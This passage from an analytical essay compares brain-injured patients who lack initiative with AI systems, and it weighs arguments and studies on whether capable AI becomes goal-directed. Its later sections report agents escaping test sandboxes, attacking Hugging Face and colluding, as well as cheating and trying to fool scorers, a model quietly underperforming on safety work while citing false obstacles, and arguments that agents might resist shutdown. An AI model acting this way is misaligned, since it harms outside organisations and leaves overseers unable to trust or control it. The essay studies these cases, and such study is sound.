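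Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether a patient can manage on a new drug. The answer depends on whether he is allergic to it and whether he will remember to take it, and the system has time to investigate only one of these. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that he will remember, and investigating would move that estimate to either 10 or 90 per cent. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that he is allergic, and searching his records would settle whether he is.

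Under the squared penalty from the bank example, an accurate forecast of *q* has an average penalty of *q*(1 − *q*). Looking into his memory cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16, while looking into the allergy cuts it from 0.09 to 0, a gain of 0.09. If the two mistakes matter equally, the system should look into his memory. But a mistake about the allergy could kill him. If that mistake counts four times as much, the gain from checking the allergy is 0.36, and the system should search his records instead.

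So Yudkowsky was right that efficient thinking needs some measure of what matters. But the doctor could supply this measure along with the question, and the system could drop it after answering. It ranks mistakes in a single answer and gives the system no reason to care about the patient next week or about being switched off tonight. As the bank example illustrates, though, a developer who grades answers by how events turn out can turn a harmless measure of accuracy into a reason to influence events.

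The businessman playing bridge must have had some way of deciding which possible hands to think about, and the goal of winning tricks provided one. Patients tended to do worse when they had to decide for themselves what to try, as in card sorting. That fits Yudkowsky's view to some extent, although damage to a separate planning circuit may explain their difficulty.

He also had an explanation for why the patients could still think. Natural selection had given people a patchwork brain, he wrote, so an injury could disable the goal system for eating and leave the one for thinking intact. In a well-designed AI, he argued, one mechanism would serve both kinds of goal. This assumes that engineers would design the mechanism. Developers of language models instead adjust a network's numbers until its outputs improve, and nobody knows whether the resulting network has one mechanism for both kinds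 of goal or separate ones.

### Running on habit

Yudkowsky argued that if the patients think normally when prodded, then most people must think by instinct, with conscious desires playing little part. He speculated that if he developed athymhormia, he might lose the desire to become better at weighing evidence, yet seem as clever as he had been in 2004, because whatever he had learned more than a year earlier had become a reflex.

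Yudkowsky concedes a good deal to Smigrodzki here. If reflexes are enough for high-level bridge, then skilled thinking can go on without much wanting. His example suggests that patients would lose the ability to improve, which is a narrower loss than losing skilled thinking altogether.

The results from KD, the man in the traffic-light game, give this some support. Healthy volunteers became bolder with practice, but he did not until he took levodopa. However, he was a single patient tested on one game, and he may have failed to improve only because the money didn't motivate him. The matrices test suggests the opposite. Its puzzles would have been unfamiliar to most patients, so a high score is hard to explain by habit, though they may have already known the general method for solving them.

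A better test would compare skills that patients had mastered long before the injury with skills they were still learning. On Yudkowsky's view, the newer skills should suffer more. The case reports don't make this comparison. They do show that patients learned what they knew before they were injured, whereas an AI system has to learn everything in training. Chai and Railton (2026) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agency can give AI systems capacities that passive systems lack, so this difference in learning may matter.

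### A poor guide, or a counterexample?

Yudkowsky asked whether generalising to AI from brain-damaged humans was any wiser than generalising from normal ones. The answer depends on the conclusion. One patient who thinks well without initiative is enough to refute the claim that every capable mind must be self-directed, but his case is very little evidence about which AI systems engineers will build.

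Smigrodzki was making a prediction about engineers, so the objection counts against him. His earlier argument about circuitry has a similar weakness. The brain's separate machinery for motivation shows that evolution built it that way, but training might produce an equivalent in an AI system without anyone intending to.

His prediction still did fairly well in one respect, since the first AI systems that millions of people used for all sorts of tasks were chat models, which never start unprompted. People disagree about whether they count as general AI. He was less right to contrast such systems with Friendly ones, because a system that only responds can still respond to requests it should refuse, and developers have put a lot of work into what their chat models will and won't help with.

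### Losing the race

Yudkowsky's last objection was that an AI capable of athymhormia would be too cognitively disadvantaged to stay in the race to the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control or prediction. He added that if such an AI did prosper, the athymhormia would disappear from its design.

The disadvantage follows only if a system needs lasting goals of its own to direct its thinking well, and the drug example suggests that it doesn't. Customers might prefer agents even if question-answering systems think just as well, but that disadvantage would be commercial, not cognitive.

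Others thought that an unmotivated intelligence would do nothing. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, assumed that an AI would need a motivational system beneath its intelligence, with curiosity as the default motive. Without curiosity, he wrote, it "just lies in the crib and dribbles". Ed Boyden, a brain engineer at MIT, made a similar point more lightly in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), suggesting that a very advanced intelligence might reflect that nothing lasts, not even the sun, and spend its time on video games.

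Neither man denied that intelligence can exist without motivation, but both doubted that intelligence alone would achieve much. That fits the professor when nobody was talking to him, though it leaves out the neurologist's questions. An AI system without motives could likewise be useful if somebody kept asking it things.

### The argument in steps

The argument from the patients is easier to assess when written out:

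1. Some people with auto-activation deficit start almost no actions or thoughts without a prompt.
2. Some of these people think about as well as healthy people when somebody prompts them.
3. So thinking well when prompted does not require the ability to start unprompted.
4. A system that starts nothing unprompted is not a self-directed agent.
5. If thinking well does not require something in a person, it does not require it in an AI system either.
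6. So an AI system can think well without being a self-directed agent.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about a small number of people. They are probably true, although the evidence for premise 2 is often just a few test scores.

Premise 4 is less secure than it looks. Bauby, the journalist with locked-in syndrome, dictated his book by responding to prompts, in pursuit of a goal he had set himself. A system could likewise keep a goal for months and act on it only when asked a question. The argument therefore needs a patient who still thinks well but has lost both his goals and his ability to act unprompted. The professor comes close, but he still made himself get up each morning, so he had kept at least one reason to act.

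Yudkowsky rejected premise 5. The argument does not need that premise if the opposing claim is about every possible mind, because a patient is then a direct counterexample. If the claim is only about AI systems, the argument needs premise 5, and no number of patients can establish it.

The patients thought about as well as a healthy adult for the length of a test or a hand of cards. If "sufficiently capable" means far more capable than any person, no patient can be a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently capable system must become self-directed.

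### Four versions of the opposing claim

People who say that capable AI systems must become self-directed agents can mean at least four different things.

| Version | What it claims | Do the patients bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Having goals is part of what "intelligent" means | Only by showing how people use the word |
| Directing thought | No system can choose what to think about without goals | Yes, at least for short tasks |
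| Long tasks | Training a system to complete long tasks will give it goals | Very little |
| Human choice | People will choose to build agents | No |

The definitional version is the easiest to answer. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, mentions a survey of over 70 definitions of intelligence, some of which equate it with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Drexler finds this too narrow, because writing an insightful reply to a prompt surely counts as intelligent.

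Even the narrow definition doesn't imply that an intelligent system has its own goals. A taxi driver can take passengers to any address in the city without wanting to go to any of them. Calling the professor unintelligent whenever he was alone would only be a decision about how to use the word "intelligent".

The patients matter most for the claim about directing thought, which combines two ideas. The first is that a thinker needs a way to judge which thoughts are worth having. The drug example supports this, and the patients don't contradict it, since a prompt can supply the standard for judging. The second is that a thinker needs lasting goals about the world outside the question. The patients are good evidence against this. The police officer had no visible wishes. The businessman took no interest in anyone around him, yet he could work out how to play a difficult hand of cards.

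The claim about human choice is about companies and their customers, so neurology is not relevant to it. Most of the current disagreement is over the claim about long tasks.

### Do long tasks teach a system to want things?

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the best-known argument for this version in 2023. By "wanting" he means only that a system's behaviour keeps steering back towards the same outcome whatever gets in the way.

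An AI system given six months to open a restaurant might find that the landlord pulls out, the council refuses a permit and the cook resigns a week before opening. To succeed, the system has to notice each problem and find a way round it while keeping its original aim. Soares concludes that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. He therefore thought it unsurprising that the language models of the time lacked both the ability and the behaviour.

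He also claims that the outcome a system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it for, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of their friends, and eventually they invented contraception. A system that is very good at getting round obstacles might pursue something its developers never intended, and it would then treat their attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

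*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post criticising a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that computers only follow instructions. It says that behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from training and is not evidence of independent agency. But Soares's argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. A system that keeps finding ways to avoid being switched off is a problem even if training fully explains why.

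Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has a better objection. If someone asks a language model how to get X, it proposes a plan, and it changes the plan when the person reports a setback. If the person then asks how to get Y, it plans for Y. In Soares's sense, the model "wants" whatever it was last asked for, so people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The serious arguments about AI risk concern wants that people can't choose or test for. Christiano thinks Soares shows, at most, that long tasks require wanting in the harmless sense, and then draws conclusions about the dangerous one.

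Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, because a system that earns high reward in many different settings may come to want the reward itself, or something that usually accompanies it. He doesn't attribute this to the length of the task.

A defender of Soares can reply that nobody can write a complete plan for a long task in advance. Even chess has too many possible continuations for an oracle to list every move before the game starts. Someone has to consult the system again after each surprise, and the system and whoever consults it then together steer towards one outcome for months.

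This is true, but it matters which part of the combination contains the goal. If a program asks a model every morning, "What is the best next step towards opening the restaurant?", the goal is a line of text that a person can read and change. Similarly, the staff who got the salesman out of bed could have taken him through a whole day of activities, one at a time, without his ever having a plan for the day.

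The training method matters too. If a reviewer scores each hour of work on whether it looks sensible, the model learns to do an hour of work that looks sensible. If the only score comes after six months and depends on whether the restaurant opened, training rewards everything that helped it open, including tricks nobody noticed. The argument that long tasks produce wanting is much stronger for the second method, which is also slower and more expensive.

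We can't learn from the patients what training would do, since nobody trained them on long tasks after their injuries. Their behaviour on long tasks mildly supports Soares. LD still could not plan complicated activities without direction three years after his overdose, even though much of his drive had come back.

### Drexler's case for responsive agency

Drexler's essay defends the opposite view. He thinks people expect any advanced intelligence to have its own goals because every intelligence they know came from evolution. An animal that didn't preserve itself left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. Developers instead select AI systems for performance on tasks, adjusting a model's numbers to improve it and keeping the designs that work best. They never score a system on whether it preserves itself.

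He compares AI systems to domestic animals. Dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did and need people to look after them, because people bred them to be useful. In the same way, training for usefulness tends to produce what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a prompt or a role. He thinks this remains workable at every level of capability.

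This is close to a description of the professor, although Drexler doesn't use the patients in his argument. He writes that intelligence and goals were "never separable" in evolved organisms, because every mental capacity developed to serve survival and reproduction. That may be true of how the capacities arose, but the patients support his case by showing that an injury in adulthood can remove most of a person's goals and leave much of their intelligence working.

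Drexler also argues that the worry about instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on lasting goals. A system can reason about such goals without acting on them, as a historian can explain a general's ambitions without sharing them.

For long tasks he recommends dividing the work, as large organisations do. Some systems would draft plans, people would choose among the plans, other systems would carry out limited pieces, and others would check the results. The plan would include regular revision, so correction would be part of the work rather than an obstacle to it. This arrangement could open the restaurant without any one system pursuing that goal for six months.

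Drexler concedes in a note that AI systems can still acquire goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. They might learn it from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and get ahead. It might also come from designs that keep a goal in place over time, from commercial pressure, or from reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Drexler calls this contingent agency because it depends on particular conditions and design choices, and he thinks developers and governments can address it.

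The disagreement with Soares is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Soares worries about systems that have learned to complete long tasks in a complicated world, and Drexler identifies reinforcement learning on such tasks as one route to contingent agency. If developers do a lot of it, what happens "by default" matters much less.

Drexler argues that reinforcement learning is less worrying than it sounds, because training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. This is convincing for chess, where nobody tips over the board during training, so the program doesn't learn to stop anyone from doing it. But an agent learning to open restaurants might often be interrupted during training, and if interruptions lowered its score, it could learn to avoid them.

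### What models do on longer tasks

Soares and Drexler both argued mostly from general principles. Some direct evidence now exists on how language models behave over many steps, but it covers only part of their disagreement.

A model's success at a long task doesn't show that the model itself kept track of the goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from how much text a model can attend to at once and whether the system stores information between steps. A model that can attend to only a little text can still complete a long task if a program repeatedly summarises what has happened. Some of the persistence that Soares attributes to a successful system may therefore come from ordinary software, just as a patient who acts only when prompted relies on the memory and patience of staff.

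Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how well models hold on to an assigned goal. Each model managed investments for a fictional hedge fund and was told to maximise profit, while news and messages from other people pushed it towards reducing emissions, which the simulation made incompatible with maximising profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, as the share of invested money in stocks that did not serve the assigned goal.

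Of the six models, only the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably over 30 steps. The newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had zero or near-zero drift. In this test, they kept returning to the same target under pressure, as Soares says a system must if it is to finish long tasks.

The researchers then ran a test that comes close to testing Christiano's objection. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions so that the goal was to reduce emissions, without sending a message to announce the change, and watched it for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as Christiano would expect. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that reasons before acting was much better at switching.

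The models that failed to switch kept pursuing a goal that nobody was giving them any longer, which is part of being self-directed. But the goal came from their earlier instructions, and their past actions were still in their input. They may not have detected the change in instructions, like someone who keeps sorting cards by colour after the rule has become shape. Menon and colleagues can't rule out that the models detected the change and chose to carry on.

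Text from another model could have the same effect. When newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Drexler would probably welcome this result, since he thinks goal-like patterns in models depend on context and can change. But it also shows that the person writing the instructions doesn't fully control the context.

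One experiment is relevant to Soares's fear that systems will end up pursuing something other than what people asked for. Models had to reduce emissions temporarily as a step towards maximising profit, then return to profit without being told. Most newer models identified when to switch back, but some then put only their new money into profitable stocks and left the old money where it was. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget. It looks more like a failure to complete the switch than a new goal of cutting emissions, although it would cost the fund money either way.

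The simulations were small, with ten runs of each test, and the results varied between runs. In a second setting, where models ranked emergency room patients, earlier text had a quite different effect.

A study of mistakes points in a similar direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split errors into two parts:

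error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an agent should order 100 chairs. If it orders 130 every time, all of its error is bias. If it orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half, its average is right and all of its error is variance. The average squared error is 900 in both cases. The paper's measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent steadily pursuing an unwanted goal should score closer to 0.

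Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Even among attempts at the same problem, longer ones were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest.

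Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The reverse order would be more worrying, because it could produce a system that excels at pursuing the wrong goal.

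This counts against the idea that longer tasks already lead models to steadily pursue unwanted goals, but the study had limits. Its tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing and models become very capable. The models also date from 2025. And the measure covers only failures, while Soares's argument is about systems that succeed, so an agent that opened the restaurant after six months of setbacks would contribute no error.

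Success also doesn't settle whether a model has goals of its own. A model that finishes a long task and stops may have had no further goal, or it may have had one that it had no reason to reveal during the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong goals may still do what people ask because doing so is useful to it.

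Neither Menon's group nor Hägele's looked for a goal that a model had picked up in training and carried between unrelated tasks. Soares expects capable systems to have such goals, and Drexler expects developers to be able to avoid them. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, scoring one after each hour of work and the other only at the end of a long project. Researchers could then give both copies a different job and see whether either still pursued a goal from the old one.

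## Where does the comparison fail?

The most important difference between the patients and a language model is that the patients acquired their abilities while they could still start things for themselves. The businessman, for example, presumably learned bridge by playing it and caring whether he won. So someone who thinks capable systems must be self-directed can fairly cite these men as evidence.

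### Does learning need agency?

Chai and Railton argue that agency is a core part of how an AI system becomes more intelligent, as well as a way for it to do more. Their reason is that acting on an expectation tests it. A child who pushes a cup off a table, expecting it to bounce, learns something about cups. The more she does on her own initiative, the more often she discovers her mistakes.

Their best example from AI is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, because human ideas about good moves no longer limited what it could learn.

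The classic evidence from animals is an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the experiment and the arguments that followed. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and its movements pulled the other round, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then put each kitten on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow side and an apparent sheer drop. Only the kittens that had walked showed that they could tell the two sides apart.

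The passengers might have become timid or slow. To check this, Held's team let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. General timidity can't explain the difference, because the same kitten took both tests.

Other researchers found the carousel result hard to repeat. One team suspected that the passengers had been bored. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. There is also doubt about what the passengers lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the suggestion that they saw exactly what the walkers saw but had not yet learned to connect it with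 their own movements.

In a related experiment, being able to start a movement was not enough for people to learn from it. Held's group gave people prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked about adapted, but those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not, and neither did those who controlled the wheelchair themselves. The people in control could start and steer as they liked, but they lacked the usual match between walking and the way the view changes. Other studies found that people could adapt without moving at all.

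Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that activity helps learning, that it is necessary for learning, and that it is part of what learning is. For depth perception, the toy-car experiments favour the first and weakest claim, though the results conflict. Bermejo and colleagues also point out that an animal can be active in one way and passive in another, because starting a movement, controlling it and keeping track of it are different things. A kitten absorbed in a toy car, for example, is not entirely passive.

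### How a model learns

A language model is first trained on text that people wrote, such as "The cake sank because I opened the oven too early." The training program feeds the network everything up to and including "too", and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next in the text. If it gave "early" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, which would be 0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5. It repeats this over a huge amount of text.

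This process includes one ingredient that Chai and Railton consider essential, a mismatch between what the system expected and what it got, but it doesn't include any action. A person who wanted a cake opened the oven and wrote down what went wrong, and the network learned from her account. People have recorded much of what they learned by trying things, so a model can have the results of agency without having exercised any.

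During this stage of training, a model can't choose its experiments. A child can drop a second cup to check what happens, but the model gets only what the text contains. If the text never describes dropping a rubber cup, the model has to guess the result from the rest.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, does involve acting. A program might give the model a programming problem, collect eight attempts and test them all. If two work, it adjusts the network to make attempts like those two more likely. *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an October 2026 article on the Romanian business site Financiarul, reports that companies now run tens of thousands of such exercises at once. They have put more effort into this stage because the gains from training on human text had begun to shrink and new text was harder to find.

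So Chai and Railton are right about the leading models of 2026, which owe part of their ability to learning by doing. But this learning involves only a limited kind of agency. AlphaZero pursued a win in every game, but a program started each one. A model in training tries to solve a problem when it receives one. Neither needs to decide when to start or to have goals between exercises. Learning by doing seems to require goals only during the attempt, and those can come from outside.

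Language models became capable without ever starting anything unprompted, so the patients add little evidence that this is possible. It is still an open question whether such a system could gain abilities beyond those of any person, for which there is no human text to learn from. AlphaZero is a better comparison for that question, and it suggests that a system would need a lot of practice of its own.

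The professor's harmlessness may come as much from his upbringing as from his lack of drive. He had presumably learned ordinary decency long before he fell silent, and nobody reports that his strokes removed it. Chai and Railton note that natural selection favoured people with emotions that make them care about one another, whereas an AI system starts from scratch and learns from human data.

### Something lost, or a part to play?

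The professor had plenty of initiative and then lost it. When KD took dopamine drugs, he looked for a job and found one, which suggests that his earlier self was still there but lacked the drive to act. A language model has no such earlier self, and if it never had goals of its own, no treatment could restore them.

A model may have no initiative of its own and still be able to play characters who have plenty. It has learned from novels, memoirs and business books, and can continue text in the voice of almost anyone in them. If someone tells it to be a tireless entrepreneur who never waits for instructions and runs it in a loop, it will write to suppliers, register a company name and draw up next week's plans. The agents in the OpenLife project sent more unrequested messages after the researchers stopped describing them as having no independent goals.

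The case reports don't describe any patient trying this. Suppose a neurologist had asked the professor to behave for an hour like a man with a hundred things to do. He had once been such a man, so he could probably have answered well if asked what one would do now. But he would then have had to get up and do it, and think of the next thing without being asked. Knowing how an energetic person behaves would not have given him the energy. LD would have had trouble too, because he did so badly on the fluency tests that he would soon have run out of ideas.

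Playing a role is easier for a model than for these patients because the role stays in its input. The sentence about the tireless entrepreneur is there every time the network produces a token, so the model doesn't need a second prompt, as the man at the lawn mower did. And for a model with access to tools, describing an action is much the same as performing it. An actor playing a thief only pockets a prop, but a model playing a thief moves real money if a program carries out the commands it writes.

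If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, the purpose in a conversation about planning a wedding belongs to the couple, not the model. But if the model cancels the caterer's booking, he still loses the work.

A patient's inertia is therefore much more stable than a model's. Nobody can talk the police officer into having ambitions for long, but one sentence may be enough to make a model appear to have them. This is a strong reason not to assume that an idle chat model is safe for the same reasons as an idle patient.

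Roles can also reduce the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often one of the company's models would compromise computer systems while working on security problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI changed both together, so the test doesn't show how much the instructions alone reduced the rate.

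### Stopping too soon and going too far

The patients' typical mistake is to stop, or never quite to begin. The best-documented failures of AI agents in 2026 went the other way.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents had to work on the test's 898 tasks separately and without internet access. Without any person telling them to, some of them exchanged messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data.

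OpenAI let outsiders look into it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at the company's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done. The investigators took no payment. They did not examine the company's safeguards or check its account of what happened.

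The agents persisted with tasks that looked impossible. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI counts this persistence among the main causes, along with cheating, unauthorised communication and a habit of adopting goals from other agents.

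Many agents didn't stop once they had an answer either. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but some had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They kept working for days, trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt's team found that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the extra work didn't raise their scores.

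The agents spent days working for a score that could no longer improve, which is close to the reverse of the grip experiment. If the patients' problem is that reward no longer motivates effort, the agents' problem is that it motivated too much effort, directed at the wrong thing.

### Why an agent would rather cheat than quit

Part of the explanation may be how the July test was scored. According to Financiarul's account of an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating.

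Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and a cheat goes unnoticed with probability *p*. Admitting defeat earns 0. Cheating earns *p* on average, so it pays however likely the agent is to be caught. If getting caught costs 1 point, cheating earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is better than quitting only if the cheat has more than an even chance of success. If an honest "I can't do this" also earns 0.3, the chance has to be above 65 per cent. An exam that gives nothing for a blank answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one teaches pupils to guess, for the same reason.

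A single test score doesn't teach a model anything by itself, so the habit must come mostly from training. OpenAI found that training reinforced complicated attempts to cheat, which became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

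Anthropic's result suggests that a tendency learned in one job can turn up in another, which the studies of goal drift and inconsistent errors did not test. The model carried over a way of working, though, not a goal that it pursued from one task to the next. Soares would regard even this as bad news, and Drexler could point out that it came from a particular training method and that a different one might not produce it.

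The incident therefore weakens the comparison more than it weakens the claim that capable systems needn't be self-directed. Somebody had given these agents a goal. They pursued it much too far and by means nobody wanted, and some drifted away from it altogether. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical". The 1,200 agents behaved so differently that any single label would be wrong about some of them.

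### What has come to light since

In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first disclosures under a new OpenAI policy, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading companies left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

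Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, from November 2026, gives a less dramatic example. After its context (the text available to the model) was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized person. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training the model to resist malicious instructions played a part. The article also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who described the summer's events as significant losses of control and thought similar ones could easily happen in financial markets.

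These reports come from disclosures and news stories, and nobody has published a rate per million tasks. An agent that quietly stops halfway is less likely to make the news than one that breaks into a company, so the contrast with the patients may be weaker than it looks.

Agents also stop before finishing some tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's own figures. In October, its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. They completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent, so most of these longer tasks still needed a person to step in. Researchers have to supervise closely because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

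A model sometimes does less than it could without saying so. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI tested its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after researchers complained that it was holding back on safety work. Astra met 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was safety testing and 16 per cent when the task was measuring ability. It cited obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, but it did find that one of its scoring tools had scored a concealed refusal higher than an open one.

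Astra's silence only slightly resembles a patient stopping halfway. The man with the unlit cigarette truthfully said he was waiting for a light. Astra's silence looks more like the cheating in July, since the scoring rewarded the wrong ending in both cases.

OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. People learn at school that it is sometimes right to stop, but these models apparently have to be taught this separately. If the reward for stopping is too large, training will produce agents that give up on hard but possible tasks and so begin to resemble the patients.

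### Three pairs of glasses

Other patients with brain damage have the opposite problem to the man at the lawn mower. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described people with damage to the frontal lobes who used whatever he put in front of them. They combed their hair when given a comb and wrote when given a pen and paper. One man already wearing glasses put on a second pair when Lhermitte laid them down, and then a third. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. He thought the frontal lobes normally keep us from depending too much on our surroundings, and that these patients had lost that restraint.

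Tim Shallice and colleagues objected in 1989 that when a doctor offers a patient an object, the patient may think he is being asked to use it. A polite person might well put on a pair of glasses for that reason. But they also found a patient who picked up and used nearby objects while he was supposed to be doing something else, which is harder to explain as politeness.

A man with auto-activation deficit may want to mow the lawn and not manage to start, whereas a man with utilization behaviour might start mowing as soon as he saw a lawn mower, even if the lawn belonged to his neighbour.

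Some of what AI agents do resembles this second man's behavior. A person can notice a password or an unlocked door and think no more about it. But a model continues from the text in its input, so when an agent finds one of these during a task, the discovery is still in its input each time it decides what to do next, and a likely continuation is to use it.

In July, an agent on the message board stopped because it recognised in its reasoning that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, though it had no good reason to trust the message. Like the third pair of glasses, the message was enough to prompt the action.

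| | Auto-activation deficit | Utilization behaviour | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off an action | Usually a request from another person | An object within reach | A task, then discoveries and messages along the way |
| What usually goes wrong | The action stops or never begins | The action is out of place | The action goes beyond the task |
| How reward affects effort | Very little, in the grip experiment | Not known from these cases | Strongly, even when no more could be gained |
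| Planning | Often poor | Not needed | Days of work, shared among many agents |

The last two rows also show where this match fails. The man with three pairs of glasses wasn't pursuing a goal. The agents were trying to pass a test, they split up the work, and some sought access that might be useful later. Utilization behaviour can explain why agents drift off their task, but not why they were so determined to beat the scorer.

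An experiment could distinguish utilization behaviour from the pursuit of a score. Researchers could give an agent an easy task and leave something tempting but irrelevant nearby, such as a folder of somebody else's passwords. If the agent used the folder even while the task was easy, that would look like utilization behaviour. If it opened the folder only when the task became too hard to do honestly, that would look like the pursuit of a score. Researchers could also add more tools while keeping the task the same, because an agent that acts on whatever it sees should stray more often when there is more to see.

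The frontal patients also show that a person can do many things nobody asked for without setting himself any goals. An AI system that is not a self-directed agent could do the same. Showing that a system sets itself no goals therefore does not show that it will leave other people's property alone.

### Hunger

A smaller difference is that the patients have bodies. The retired police officer never asked for food, but he still needed it, so somebody had to feed him. His needs still gave him reasons to act, but those reasons no longer motivated him.

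Unlike a patient, a model has nothing like thirst that could turn into a goal if its circumstances changed. It needs chips and electricity, but people supply them, and a model that has gone a month without a question is no worse off.

An animal's self-preservation starts with its body, which a model doesn't have. This counts slightly in favour of the view that capable systems can go without goals of their own. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on having a body, and an agent might resist being switched off because it needs to keep running to finish a spreadsheet.

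Needs also seem to matter less to initiative than one would expect. The police officer had needs but sat still, while the agents in July worked for days without any. Chai and Railton give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up from time to time, checks how dusty the floor is and cleans if it has to. It has no need for a clean floor, but it starts without being told, which the travelling salesman could not do in the morning.

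## How easily can initiation be added from outside?

The travelling salesman got dressed each morning because somebody came in and encouraged him. Families of patients like him often have to do this prompting indefinitely. Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits*, point out that constant reminding can exhaust the carer and feel like nagging to the patient. A machine can do some of the reminding instead.

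### R.P. and her pager

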